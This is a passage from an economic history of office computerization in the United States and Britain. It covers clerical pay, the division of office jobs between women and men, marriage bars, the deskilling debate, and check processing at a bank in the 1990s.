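So different people lost out in the two cases. Large insurers and manufacturers protected their existing clerks and hired fewer new ones, while the telephone companies' older operators lost their careers and later generations found other work. The young women who might have become operators did well partly because office work was growing, and the same growth probably helped school leavers in the 1950s. The young women did less well in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left demand for labor weak.

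## What happened to clerical pay?

Clerks whose companies bought the first office computers in the 1950s rarely lost pay, and nearly a third of those who stayed moved up a grade within 18 months. But all 27 clerical jobs that the US government surveyed at life insurers in both 1971 and 1980 paid less in 1980 after allowing for inflation, typically by about a sixth. Computers probably weren't the main cause, because pay fell by similar amounts in the jobs they were creating and the jobs they were eliminating.

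### Pay grades after the computer arrived

In the offices Weinberg studied, 2,372 clerks and supervisors from the affected units were still with their companies a year after installation and had usable grade records. Of these, 1,599 had the same grade as 18 months earlier, 740 (31 percent) had a higher one, and 33 had a lower one. A higher grade meant a higher salary, but a lower grade didn't always mean a pay cut, because many companies let people keep their old pay. At one office this annoyed the clerks who normally did the lower-grade work, because the newcomers earned more than they did. They calmed down when managers explained that the newcomers would soon move on.

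It's hard to say how many of the 740 promotions the computer caused. If a clerk could normally expect a promotion every five years, about 30 percent would have moved up in any 18 months, with or without a computer. The real rate in these offices is unknown, but 85 percent of the promotions went to people under 45, many of whom would have been due one anyway. To make room for promotions, personnel officials at one large company suggested creating temporary senior positions and paying for them by leaving junior vacancies open, but they admitted that this was easier to propose than to do.

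The average grade rose slightly, partly because companies in the study eliminated routine, low-paid positions as they fell vacant. Suppose a unit has six junior clerks on $60 a week and four senior clerks on $90, for an average of $72. If three of the juniors quit and the company doesn't replace them because the computer now does their work, the average for the remaining seven is about $77, or 7 percent more, even though nobody has had a raise.

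The new computer jobs also raised average pay. Companies set pay for these jobs with their existing job evaluation systems. At one large office, personnel staff described each job and gave it points for training, experience, mental ability, working conditions and several kinds of responsibility. Most of the points for a console operator's job were for mental ability and responsibility for performance.

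Pay for the new computer jobs varied. At one office, console operators earned $397 to $654 a month, while tabulating machine operators earned $245 to $348. The people who ran the computer's printers and other auxiliary equipment were on the same pay scale as the tabulating machine operators. At a unionized office, console operators and programmers earned only about 5 percent more than the best-paid clerks in machine accounting.

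Of the 741 people who transferred to computer work from elsewhere in their companies, 83 percent moved up a grade. One was a 47-year-old correspondence clerk at an insurer, with a high school education and 28 years' service, whose pay rose from $129 a week to just over $160 when he became a programmer.

But there were too few computer staff to change average pay much. The 20 offices had about 46 each, or roughly 1 percent of an office of 4,000. If they earned 50 percent more than everyone else, they would have raised the office's average pay by about half a percent. Some companies also limited the cost of changing pay scales. One union contract allowed changes after six months' experience with the new methods, provided they cost no more than $100,000 a year.

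### Life insurance clerks in the 1970s

The best figures on what clerical pay could buy come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage surveys of life insurers. In *Women in the Automated Office*, a study of clerical unions, the Vanderbilt sociologist Cornfield (1985) compared the surveys of December 1971 and February 1980 and converted the pay in both to 1967 prices. The table shows average weekly pay for some of the 27 jobs, with A as the highest grade.

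| Job and grade | 1971 | 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary, A | $141.80 | $124.60 | −12% |
| Computer operator, A | $135.60 | $117.70 | −13% |
| Computer operator, C | $107.20 | $81.80 | −24% |
| Tape librarian | $105.10 | $80.60 | −23% |
| Accounting clerk, A | $100.60 | $81.80 | −19% |
| Keypunch operator, A | $91.50 | $78.80 | −14% |
| File clerk, A | $87.80 | $69.90 | −20% |
| Keypunch operator, B | $80.00 | $66.70 | −17% |
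| Accounting clerk, B | $79.60 | $70.70 | −11% |
| Typist, B | $73.00 | $61.60 | −16% |
| Premium ledger card clerk | $72.10 | $66.70 | −7% |
| File clerk, C | $67.20 | $55.10 | −18% |

Consumer prices roughly doubled between the two surveys, and pay did not keep up in any of the 27 groups. After inflation, the losses ranged from 7 percent for premium ledger card clerks to 29 percent for one grade of claim approver. Keypunch operators, at 14 and 17 percent, were close to the middle.

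Census figures show a smaller decline. Women clerical workers in insurance earned an average of $3,769 in 1969 and $3,741 in 1979, again in 1967 prices, a fall of less than 1 percent. Earnings fell 5 percent for male managers in the industry and 9 percent for male professionals, but rose 5 percent for salesmen.

The census measures annual earnings, which can hold steady even when weekly pay for a given job falls, if women work more hours or weeks. It also averages across all clerical jobs, and the better-paid ones were growing. Between 1970 and 1980 the number of secretaries in insurance rose by 32 percent, while the number of typists and stenographers fell by 30 percent. This raised the average, as unfilled junior positions had in the 1950s. The weekly figures are therefore the better guide to pay within a particular job.

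Cornfield doesn't compare clerks' earnings with those of the average American worker, but he describes falling real earnings as a general problem of the decade that pushed many women into full-time work. So part of the clerks' loss was probably common to workers outside offices.

The series begins in 1971, after most large insurers had computerized their main clerical work, so it can't show how pay changed during the conversion. It also leaves out banks, including their tellers, proof machine operators and bookkeeping machine operators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveyed bank pay, for example in December 1976, so a historian could build a similar series for those jobs. Without one, we can't assume that bank clerks' pay followed the insurance pattern.

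### Were computers to blame?

Clerical pay did not fall most in the jobs that were disappearing, as it should have if computers had driven pay down by reducing the need for particular clerks. The number of computer operators in insurance more than tripled in the 1970s, yet their real weekly pay fell by between 13 and 24 percent, depending on grade. The number of file clerks fell by 19 percent, and their pay fell by between 17 and 20 percent. Pay fell least for premium ledger card clerks, whose work computers had been taking over since the 1950s.

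This comparison could miss an effect that spread across all clerical jobs. A file clerk whose job disappears may look for work as a keypunch operator, and if enough people do this, they hold down keypunch operators' pay as well. But in that case, growth in the total number of clerks should have stopped or at least slowed sharply, and in insurance the number rose by 31 percent over the decade. Since employment rose while pay fell, the cause seems more likely to be that more people were looking for clerical work, or that raises lagged behind prices, than that employers needed fewer clerks.

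More people were looking for work. By 1982 about 63 percent of married women aged 20 to 44 were in the labor force, a record at the time. Many of them went into clerical work because employers offered women little else. In insurance, women held about 85 percent of clerical jobs, and more than 70 percent of the women in the industry did clerical work. When most women have to compete for the same few kinds of job, a rise in the number seeking work lowers pay in those jobs more than it would if they could apply for any job.

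Clerks also had little bargaining power. The share of life insurance office workers with a union contract rose from 2 percent in 1961 to 5 percent in 1980, while about 21 percent of all American workers belonged to a union. Very few insurance clerks could therefore negotiate raises together when prices rose sharply. But union membership explains little about which clerks earned more, since offices with 1,000 or more employees generally had fewer union members than smaller ones but paid about 10 percent more.

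All of this happened at once, and nobody has properly separated the effects. Hunt and Hunt wrote that a rigorous study of technology and clerical work would need data on how much equipment offices used and how much work clerks produced, and that no such data existed. They had to infer the effect of technology from employment trends. They also left out the supply of workers, although they considered it crucial to the balance between clerks and jobs. An estimate of how much computers alone changed clerical pay before 1980 would need the missing data and would have to account for the supply of workers.

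### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Wage data are better for the years after 1980, and they show that computers can raise pay in one clerical job while lowering it in another. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT explain the difference by which of a job's tasks computers take over.

Suppose an accounts clerk spends half her day copying figures, which anyone could do, and half finding out why two sets of accounts disagree, which takes two years to learn. If a computer does the copying, she can spend the whole day on the disagreements. Her work is worth more, and only people with her training can compete for the job, so her pay rises. If a computer works out the disagreements instead, only the copying is left. Anyone can now do the job, so more people enter it and the pay falls.

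In the formal version, each task has a difficulty *t* between 0 and 1, and a worker with expertise *e* can do it only if *e* ≥ *t*. Machines can do every task up to a level *I*, which rises over time. Take a job whose hardest task has difficulty 0.6. As *I* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, machines take over more of the job's easier tasks, and pay rises. When *I* reaches 0.6, machines take over the last task that needed training. Pay drops suddenly to the unskilled level, and employment jumps.

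The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every job includes some simple work that machines can't do, since otherwise people would have nothing left to do once the skilled tasks were gone. The second is that customers buy much more of a service when its price falls, since otherwise employers would need fewer clerks as each one worked faster.

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured the expertise a task needed by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. For file clerks, one lost task was operating a keypunch, and one new task was typing file numbers into a computer. The tasks that file clerks lost were simpler than the rest of the job, so losing them raised its average expertise.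 But the new tasks were simpler still, and adding them roughly cancelled out the increase.

The two best examples are both clerical. Pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Change | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |

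In 1980 inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers, explain how the two jobs diverged. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with difficult reconciliations and problems to solve. Inventory clerks were left mostly counting and stocking shelves after inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and price calculations that had needed training.

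Across all 303 occupations, those that came to need more expertise tended to pay more and employ fewer people. A rise of one standard deviation in expertise went with an 18 percent rise in pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a 5 percent fall in employment per decade. Occupations that gained tasks tended to add workers and pay more, whatever the expertise those tasks needed.

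The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size. On its own, the change in expertise explains only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations. Expertise rose faster in clerical work than in any other broad group of occupations, but by only about 0.03 standard deviations a decade. At the estimated rate, this would raise pay by about half a percent per decade. Clerical pay grew by about 4 percent a decade, compared with 6 percent for all workers, so other influences mattered much more.

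The figures for accounting clerks have other possible explanations. Companies may have needed fewer clerks once each clerk could do more, which Autor and Thompson accept as plausible. Average pay would also rise if the lowest-paid clerks left and the others earned the same, as in the example of the seven clerks. The data weren't precise enough to separate raises for people who stayed from changes in who held the jobs. For inventory clerks, the growth of online shopping must account for many of the new jobs, but it doesn't explain why pay fell.

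### Do bookkeepers and tellers fit?

The bookkeepers at Bank of America don't fit the theory well. ERMA took over posting, the difficult part of their job, so the theory would suggest lower pay and more bookkeepers. Instead the job disappeared, because too little simple work remained to sustain it. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that telephone operators and some office machine operators, whose numbers collapsed after 1980, also run counter to their model. Tabulating machine operators probably do too. There is no good evidence on what the displaced bookkeepers earned afterwards, beyond the report that 45 percent of them moved to better-paid jobs.

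Insurance accounting clerks in the 1970s don't fit the pattern either. The top grade earned 26 percent more than the lower grade in 1971 but only 16 percent more in 1980. If computers were already removing the simpler parts of the work, these clerks' pay should have risen relative to that of other clerks, and the most skilled should have gained the most. The evidence is weak because it covers one industry over nine years of high inflation, but it is a reason not to assume that the later pattern held in the first decades of office computing.

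For tellers, the prediction depends on which of their tasks were difficult. Cash machines took over simple withdrawals and deposits. If those were the easy part of the job, tellers' pay should have risen and their numbers fallen. But terminals had already taken over looking up balances and much of the arithmetic of checking a day's work. Autor and Thompson argue that simple calculations like these were often the most skilled part of basic clerical jobs. If that was true of tellers, their pay should have fallen and their numbers risen.

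The number of tellers rose for decades and then fell, which could fit either reading, and branches and smartphones explain much of that pattern without the theory. Pay would help to settle the question, but Autor and Thompson give only a combined average for 1980 and 2018, about $11.70 an hour. That was low even for clerical work, as was the expertise the job required. Without separate figures for the two years, we can't tell whether tellers' pay rose or fell.

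Scarce expertise helps explain the pay of the first computer staff. Autor and three other economists found that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people yet know how to do them, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. In the 1950s hardly anyone could run a computer, and console operators earned as much as the supervisors of tabulating sections. By 1971 the lowest grade of computer operator at a life insurer earned only 7 percent more than a senior accounting clerk, and in 1980 the two earned the same. Senior operators kept more of their advantage, earning 26 percent more than the lowest grade in 1971 and 44 percent more in 1980.

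## How did computers change the division of jobs between women and men?

At first, computers changed the division of jobs between women and men very little. Women had done most of the routine office work before computers, and in the new computer departments they did nearly all the keypunching, while men wrote the programs, operated the machines and supervised. Women moved into computer operator jobs in large numbers in the 1970s and held 63 percent of them by 1982.

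### How clerical work became women's work

Women's share of American clerical workers rose from 2.5 percent in 1870 to 52.5 percent in 1930, according to Marketplace's *How the typewriter propelled women into the office* (2021). Typewriters and adding machines spread through offices in the same years, but they may not fully explain the change, because women took over some office jobs much faster than others. In the 1930 census, women dominated typing and stenography but were only 35 percent of general clerks, the largest group.

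Bookkeeping shifted from men to women partly because accounting became a separate job. *The Changing Genderization of Bookkeeping in the United States, 1870–1930* (Wootton and Kemmerer, 1996) connects the two changes. Bookkeepers who recorded entries and left their interpretation to accountants needed less training and could not rise as far.

The historian Sharon Hartman Strom studied bookkeeping from 1910 to 1950 for the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987). She gave equal weight to new calculating machines and to how managers reorganized the work. The number of bookkeepers grew and women became the majority, but bookkeepers spent more of their time at machines and had fewer chances to move up. Strom's *Beyond the Typewriter* (1994), which covers offices before 1930, also examines the influence of scientific management, personnel departments and high school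 vocational classes.

A 1929 newspaper report, *Day of Mechanical Bank Clerk Approaches*, warned middle-class families that banks might no longer offer their sons an automatic job, because they would hire "girl operators" on lower pay to run the new machines. The report also questioned how juniors would now learn customers' signatures, which they had picked up by posting passbooks by hand and later used to spot forgeries at the counter.

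Employers sometimes moved work from men to women without a machine. In 1930 the minister in charge of the British Post Office told Parliament how its savings bank had moved work this way over the previous three years. The bank had made fuller use of adding machines, but it had also passed routine work from male clerical officers to writing assistants and typists, and given women the job of distributing correspondence. Strom's *Foreword* to a book on British clerks summarizes a Canadian study, which similarly concluded that offices mechanized unevenly and that managers decided which tasks were for women.

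The economic historian Claudia Goldin, in *Women's Employment and Technological Change*, argues that women entered offices when employers could divide the work into small tasks and check it cheaply. One manufacturer put counters on its typewriters and paid typists an extra one and a half cents for every 240 strokes beyond an expected 144,000. Piece rates like this did not last in offices. High schools and commercial courses had begun to teach office skills, so employers could test applicants before hiring them and pay everyone in a group the same daily rate.

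More schooling also greatly increased the number of women who could do clerical work. Median schooling rose from about nine years to 12 among women born in the first decade of the 20th century. In 1950, 49 percent of white working women in their early twenties had clerical or sales jobs, compared with 14 percent of those around 60.

### Rules against married women

Many employers kept their women clerks young by refusing to employ wives. In *Marriage Bars*, Goldin (1988) studied these rules using the US Women's Bureau's records of interviews with office managers in 1931 and 1940. Some companies would not hire married women, and some also dismissed women who married. In 1931, just over half of the women in the offices she studied worked for companies that refused to hire married women, either as a rule or at a manager's discretion.

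Insurers were among the strictest employers about married women. In Kansas City and Philadelphia in 1940, 13 of 26 insurers had a rule against hiring married women, and 11 had a rule against keeping clerks who married. Six of the 11 banks had a rule against hiring married women, but only one had a rule against keeping clerks who married. The Depression led more companies to adopt these rules, but many already had them.

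Samuel Cohn's *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing* (1985) suggests why a company might dismiss clerks it had trained. Cohn, a sociologist, studied a British railway and the Post Office, which both paid clerks more each year whether or not their output rose. He argues that employers wanted women to leave before their pay exceeded the value of routine work. Both employers gave a dowry to women who married after at least six years' service.

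Goldin doubts that this explains the American marriage bars. A typist who started at $70 a month in 1940, and whose work was worth a steady $73, would have been paid about $80 a month after ten years. The company's loss of about $7 a month was fairly small, and companies let single women stay as long as they liked. About half of the companies with some kind of marriage bar refused to hire married women but kept clerks who married while working there.

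She argues that managers expected newly married women to treat the job as temporary, and that a fixed rule was easier than judging each clerk, especially in companies with set pay scales and promotion from within. She estimates that in 1931 an office with 300 employees and a 40-hour week had a 3.5 percent chance of having a rule to dismiss women when they married, or 14.9 percent if it also promoted from within.

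The rules had nearly disappeared by the end of the 1950s, before any federal law banned sex discrimination in hiring, because employers were running short of young single women. Single women aged 16 to 24 who had left school made up 9.7 percent of women of working age in 1940, 5.8 percent in 1950 and 4.1 percent in 1960. Birth rates had fallen in the 1920s and 1930s, more girls were staying in school, and women were marrying earlier. This shortage was probably one reason Bank of America had trouble replacing its bookkeepers. A bank could respond by hiring older married women, buying machines, or both.

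### Who got the computer jobs?

In Weinberg's 1960 study, the typical programmer was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education. The best count by sex comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of insurers and is for January 1963.

| Work | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypunching and verifying | 5,599 | 32 | 99% |
| Other clerical support | 2,818 | 611 | 82% |
| Planning and programming | 509 | 2,781 | 15% |
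| Operating the computer and its equipment | 289 | 1,932 | 13% |
| Supervising | 64 | 534 | 11% |
| Maintenance | 1 | 68 | 1% |
| All computer staff | 9,280 | 5,958 | 61% |

Women were a majority of the computer staff, but nine in ten of them did keypunching or clerical support. Nearly half of the men planned or wrote programs, compared with about one woman in 18. Women were also more exposed to the next round of automation, because 60 percent of them were keypunch and verifier operators, whose work insurers were already trying to eliminate with scanners and marked cards.

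Companies filled most of the jobs in the table from their own staff. At 35 insurers that gave details, 90 percent of console operators and 91 percent of computer supervisors had come from elsewhere in the company. Nearly half of all insurance employees were women, yet only 10 percent of console operators were, so a shortage of women to choose from can't explain the table.

Education explains only part of the gap between men and women in programming. The correspondence clerk who became a programmer in Weinberg's study had just a high school education, and plenty of women clerks had as much schooling. Night work doesn't explain much of the gap, since many keypunch operators also worked nights while companies converted their files.

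The preference for people who had run tabulating machines probably mattered more. If most of them were men, the division of jobs between women and men carried over from the tabulating room to the computer room.

British evidence suggests that a job's status mattered more than experience with earlier machines in deciding whether men or women got it. In *Programmed Inequality* (2017), the historian Mar Hicks writes that women in the civil service had run the punched-card machines and many of the early computers, in a separate, low-paid grade of machine operators. In the 1960s officials came to see computers as management tools and recruited young men for the better posts. Some women trained men who then became their superiors. The women had the experience that American companies said they wanted, but it didn't get them the senior jobs.

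### Operators and tellers

In the United States, women's share of computer operators rose from 38 percent in 1972 to 63 percent in 1982, by Hunt and Hunt's figures. The share rose mostly because women got most of the new jobs. The number of operators roughly tripled in the 1970s, according to the census. If there were 100 operators in 1972 and 300 in 1982, the number of women rose from 38 to 189 and the number of men from 62 to 111, so women would have taken about three-quarters of the added jobs.

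The 1972 share was far above the 13 percent at insurers in 1963. The change probably began in the 1960s, though the two figures cover different employers and so don't measure a trend exactly.

Bank teller jobs shifted toward women earlier, and much of the shift happened before tellers had computer terminals. The number of women tellers more than tripled in the 1950s, according to *Women in the Labor Force*, which uses the 1960 census. The total number of tellers only about doubled that decade, so men must have held at least three in ten teller jobs in 1950. By 1980 women held more than 90 percent of them.

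### Black women and office work

The change in who held office jobs was at least as large for Black women, though it came later. In 1910, 95 percent of employed Black women worked in agriculture or in domestic and personal service, compared with 43 percent of employed white women born in the United States. The share for Black women was still 77 percent in 1940 but was under 30 percent by 1980, according to Goldin.

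Differences in schooling explain some of the delay. Black women born in 1900 had about three years less schooling than white women of the same age, but the gap was only half a year for those born around 1950. Black women's high school completion rose about two decades after white women's. Employers' rules also played a part. Women's Bureau interviewers recorded discrimination against Black and Jewish applicants in 1931 and 1940. Managers answered them with a frankness that Goldin thought impossible to get in the 1980s.

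Black women entered clerical work in large numbers mainly while banks and insurers were computerizing. The timing helped in that clerical employment was growing quickly, but it may also have hurt them, because recent recruits were more likely to start in entry-level jobs such as keypunching. The 1963 insurance survey doesn't show whether this happened, because its figures for computer staff are broken down by sex but not by race.

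### Machines, wages, schooling and the law

Computers changed which jobs existed more than they changed who got them. They removed bookkeeping jobs that women held and created keypunching jobs that also went to women, while men took most of the new technical jobs.

Goldin found that, between 1890 and 1980, industries with faster productivity growth tended to employ a larger share of women, but the effect was small. If women made up 40 percent of all workers, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with about one extra percentage point of women in an industry. She had to leave out clerical work as a separate category because it had no usable productivity figures, so the result is weak evidence about offices.

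Lower pay is a more obvious reason for employers to hire women, but it doesn't explain why they hired women for routine work and men for jobs that could lead to promotion. From 1950 to 1980, women who worked full time earned roughly 60 percent of what men did. If employers had only wanted to save money, they should have been most eager to hire women as programmers and console operators, where salaries were high.

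Office hiring rules in 1940 show the same preference in lower-level jobs. About 45 percent of the companies in Goldin's sample considered only men for at least one job. Most of these were starting jobs, such as messenger, mail boy and file clerk. Excluding women from a messenger's job would not reduce a company's wage costs, but it makes sense if the company expected to promote its messengers.

More schooling and longer working lives gradually weakened the case for such rules. The share of women who finished college rose fastest among those born after 1940, who reached the job market in the 1960s. By the early 1980s most married women under 45 had a job or were looking for one, so a manager could no longer assume that a woman he trained to run a computer would soon leave.

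Equal employment law arrived at about the same time. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination in hiring and promotion, and in 1972 Congress gave the agency that enforced it the power to sue private employers. The law could explain the rise in women operators, but so could the huge demand for operators in the same decade, and we can't tell from national totals how much each contributed. The law clearly mattered in some places. Airlines were still dismissing flight attendants who married after other employers had stopped doing so, and United lost a class action over it. But the law can't explain the change among tellers in the 1950s or the end of marriage bars in offices.

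The most convincing account combines these causes. Employers reserved entry-level jobs that could lead to promotion for men, and they relaxed this practice when young single women became scarce and married women kept working. The law probably sped up the change in computer operating, but the figures don't support a more precise claim.

### Did the jobs get worse as women arrived?

Women's clerical pay fell relative to pay in manufacturing during the decades when they first entered offices in large numbers, according to Goldin (1980), in *The Historical Evolution of Female Earnings Functions and Occupations*. After 1890, women's clerical employment grew five times as fast as their employment in manufacturing. Because relative pay fell even as employers hired many more women, the supply of clerical workers must have grown faster than demand, and high schools were graduating many more women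 who could type and keep books.

In the 1970s, the lowest grade of computer operator at life insurers lost its pay advantage over senior accounting clerks just as the job opened to women. The number of men in the occupation was probably still rising, so it is unlikely that these changes happened because men were leaving a declining job.

It is hard to establish whether more women looking for operators' jobs held pay down, or whether employers opened the job to women because they already regarded it as routine. In the civil service Hicks describes, men instead moved into the job as it gained status. Women also earned less than men within the new computer occupations. In the National Research Council volume, the economists Myra Strober and Carolyn Arnold suggest that this was partly because women were less likely to work in high-technology industries.

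The most useful evidence on promotion prospects comes from *White-Collar Proletariat* (1984), Rosemary Crompton and Gareth Jones's study of clerks at a British bank, insurer and local authority. They argue that men could expect to rise out of routine clerical work only because women stayed in it. Suppose an office recruits 25 men and 75 women and will have 20 senior posts to fill. If the women leave or are never considered, four in five of the men will be promoted. If everyone competes on equal terms, one in five of the men will be.

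Promotion usually required unbroken service, professional examinations and a willingness to move to another branch, and women with children found all three difficult. An employer could therefore fill its management with men even if its rules treated every recruit alike.

The arrangement became harder to maintain because it depended on a large number of routine posts and a steady departure of the women who held them. Computers were removing many of the posts, while more women were staying at work after they married and taking the examinations. A young man who joined a bank in the 1980s therefore had more rivals for each promotion than his father would have had, and fewer years of routine work in which to learn the business.

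## Did the remaining work need more skill or less?

When the first computers arrived, some clerks were moved into narrower jobs, mostly preparing data for the machine. From the 1970s, as more clerks worked directly at terminals, employers often combined tasks into broader jobs that took longer to learn. In both periods, computers removed mostly simple work. By the 1980s and 1990s, the loss of simple work was also making it harder for people with only a high school education to get into the better office jobs.

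### The deskilling argument

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made the best-known case that office work was becoming less skilled. Braverman argued that employers have specialists design the method and give each worker a small part of it to carry out, which makes workers cheaper to hire and easier to replace and supervise. He thought that offices were following factories in dividing work this way and that computers were speeding up the change.

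Keypunching was the strongest example for the view that the remaining work needed less skill. A bookkeeper at Bank of America in 1955 posted checks and watched for overdrafts and stopped payments. A keypunch operator typed figures from a form onto a card all day and didn't need to know what they meant. A verifier then typed the same figures again to catch her mistakes.

In *Degraded and Deskilled* (1977), the sociologists Evelyn Nakano Glenn and Roslyn Feldberg applied the argument to women clerks. They called the change in clerical work "proletarianization," meaning that clerks' working conditions were becoming more like those of factory workers. Large offices split the work into specialized jobs and controlled it through rules, machines and production counts instead of a boss who knew the clerk personally. Cornfield, who drew on their research, noted that unions did better among clerks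 at the bottom of the office hierarchy. In 1980 about 13 percent of women who operated office machines belonged to a union, compared with 4.5 percent of women bookkeepers. He thought this was because machine operators had less personal contact with managers, though the two groups also worked for different kinds of employer.

The claim that clerical work was becoming less skilled is older than the office computer. *De-Skilling and Technological Change*, a chapter of Samuel Cohn's book on British clerks, cites a version from 1935. Writers often compared later clerks with the nineteenth-century clerk, who did a variety of tasks, took on minor management duties and sometimes advised on financial decisions. That comparison exaggerates the loss of skill because, as companies grew, they divided the earlier clerk's work between clerks and a new class of salaried managers. A fair comparison would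 include both groups.

Keypunch operators were also a small group, about 2 percent of American clerical workers in both 1970 and 1980, according to adjusted census figures. Many typists had repetitive jobs too, but most clerks did a mix of tasks, and no machine set their pace.

### The case against deskilling

The sociologist Paul Attewell criticized Braverman's theory in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987). One difficulty is that the theory can't be tested by looking only at the jobs that got worse. If a company splits a job into simple pieces and then automates them, the simple jobs disappear, and the average remaining job may need more skill than before. Routine tasks are also the easiest to program, so a manager who wants only to cut costs will tend to automate them first.

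In *New Technologies, New Skills* (1986), Paul Adler, a management scholar who had studied bank automation, described what the remaining work demanded. When clerks passed paper along a line, the next clerk or the evening check of the day's totals would usually catch an error. When a teller posted a deposit at a terminal, the entry changed the customer's balance immediately, and other parts of the system might act on it. She needed less arithmetic, but she had to take more responsibility and understand how her entries affected records she couldn't see.

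Attewell also pointed out that researchers mean different things by skill. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) summarize the problem in *Upstairs, Downstairs*. Some researchers rank jobs by complexity, but then have to decide whether biological research is more complex than running a large organization. Others stress that ordinary abilities, such as following a conversation in a noisy room, take great skill even though people learn them without much conscious effort. Computers at the time were bad at many of these abilities, so a task could be easy for almost any adult and still be very hard to automate.

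A National Academies panel mostly rejected the view that new technology reduces the skill that work requires. *Technological Change and the Work Environment*, a chapter of the panel's 1987 report on technology and employment, argued that tellers, clerks and machine operators would take over work that middle managers had done. The panel expected workers to handle more tasks each and to need more training. It also cited a study of the whole workforce, which found that industries shifted toward more skilled occupations from 1970 to 1980.

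Occupational statistics can't settle the question, because they show how many people hold each job but not what the job involves. If a company employs as many accounting clerks as before but gives each one duller work, the statistics don't change. The panel acknowledged this problem and relied heavily on a few case studies.

### Insurance clerks at the terminal

In a chapter of the National Research Council volume that also includes Strom's history of bookkeeping, Barbara Baran studied how insurers reorganized their offices. She found evidence that the work needed more skill at some times and less at others.

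Insurers had divided their clerks into specialized units before they had computers, and the first computers strengthened this arrangement. These machines worked in batches, so they needed a large amount of data at once, all in the same format. When someone applied for car insurance, an underwriter, who decided whether to insure the applicant and on what terms, read the application and passed it on. A rating clerk looked up the price, a coding clerk turned the details into numbers, and a keypunch operator and a verifier typed them. The computer processed the punched cards overnight, and other clerks checked, mailed and filed the results. If the rating clerk had used the wrong table, nobody might notice for days, and the papers then had to go back to the earlier clerks.

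Terminals let a clerk do most of this in one sitting. She could type the applicant's details straight into the computer, which checked them for gaps, calculated the price and compared the driver's record with the company's rules. If the application was ordinary, the computer approved it and produced the policy. Baran described the new job as multi-activity. The clerk did the work of several former clerks and handled standard cases that had once gone to an underwriter. Underwriters kept the unusual and expensive ones.

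It's hard to say how much more skill this took. Clerks needed to know several stages of the process and often had to explain decisions to agents or customers. But the program contained the rules for accepting a driver, so a clerk who entered a driver's two accidents and read out a refusal hadn't judged the risk herself. The broader job required more knowledge and better communication, but only a little more judgment.

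Insurers needed fewer people for coding, typing and filing, and Baran expected the least-skilled clerks to lose the most jobs. The census figures fit that expectation. Insurers had fewer typists and file clerks in 1980 than in 1970, but many more clerks overall.

Her other main finding was that the better jobs offered weaker prospects. In the older office, a school leaver could start as a file clerk, move to rating, and perhaps become a senior clerk or an underwriter's assistant, though few women got as far as underwriting. Computers removed several of these steps by taking over filing, simple rating and routine underwriting. The clerk at the terminal had a better job than a file clerk, but the next job up was now a specialist position, which companies increasingly filled with college graduates. Thierry Noyelle, another contributor to the volume, found a similar change across service industries.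 Employers hired more skilled people from outside, and on-the-job training became a less reliable way up.

Unlike Baran, the National Academies panel did not expect new technology to reduce promotion within companies. But its best evidence, the shift toward skilled occupations, doesn't test her claim. If an insurer sheds 100 file clerks and hires 40 college graduates, its workforce becomes more skilled even though no file clerk has been promoted. Settling the question would require records of individual clerks' careers before and after the change, like those Feigenbaum and Gross assembled for telephone operators. Baran's evidence on promotion came from how companies organized jobs and recruited, so it is better evidence that promotion paths had changed than of how many people lost out as a result.

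### Two floors of one bank

The clearest evidence on what determines how much skill the work needs comes from a change in the 1990s. Autor and colleagues studied two check-handling departments at one of the 20 largest American banks, which they gave the pseudonym Cabot Bank. They interviewed workers and managers 25 times over 15 months, watched the work for about ten hours in each department, and got the bank's figures on pay and productivity.

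The bank introduced check imaging in 1994. A camera photographed each check as it went through the sorter, so staff could look at it on a screen instead of passing the paper around. By 1999, software could read the amounts from about 57 percent of the pictures.

Deposit processing, on the ground floor, handled 2.8 million checks a day. Until the 1990s, proof machine operators did nearly all the work there. They removed staples, turned the checks to face the same way, keyed the amounts and traced any errors. The bank then divided this job into four parts and gave one to the computer. The table shows staff per million checks and hourly pay in 1998 dollars.

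| Task | Who did it in 1988 | Who did it in 1998 | Staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples and turn checks | Proof machine operator | Check preparer | 16 | $9.51 |
| Key clearly written amounts | Proof machine operator | Computer | – | – |
| Key amounts the computer couldn't read | Proof machine operator | Keyer | 15 | $10.00 plus bonus |
| Find errors in deposits | Proof machine operator | Image balancer | 22 | $11.00 |
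| *All tasks* | *67 staff at $10.03* | | *53* | |

The department needed about a fifth fewer people for the same number of checks. Nobody lost a job, because the bank was buying other banks and the total number of checks was growing quickly.

Check preparers, who held about 30 percent of the new jobs, needed less skill than the proof machine operators had and were paid 5 percent less. Image balancers also had a narrower job than the operators, but it consisted of the hardest part of the old work and paid 10 percent more. Most of the operators became image balancers after 36 hours of classes, which began with computer games to teach them to use a mouse, and two weeks' help from an experienced colleague.

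The best keyers earned about $13.50 an hour with their bonuses, more than anyone else in the department. They had to read bad handwriting very quickly, which takes little education but was beyond the software. Image balancing involved more problem-solving and paid less. If keyers on average earned halfway between the basic rate and the top, average pay in the department came to about $10.75, or 7 percent more than in 1988. Pay also became more unequal, as one would expect when employers price each task separately. The keyers' advantage was already shrinking because better software left them fewer checks to read.

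### Exceptions processing

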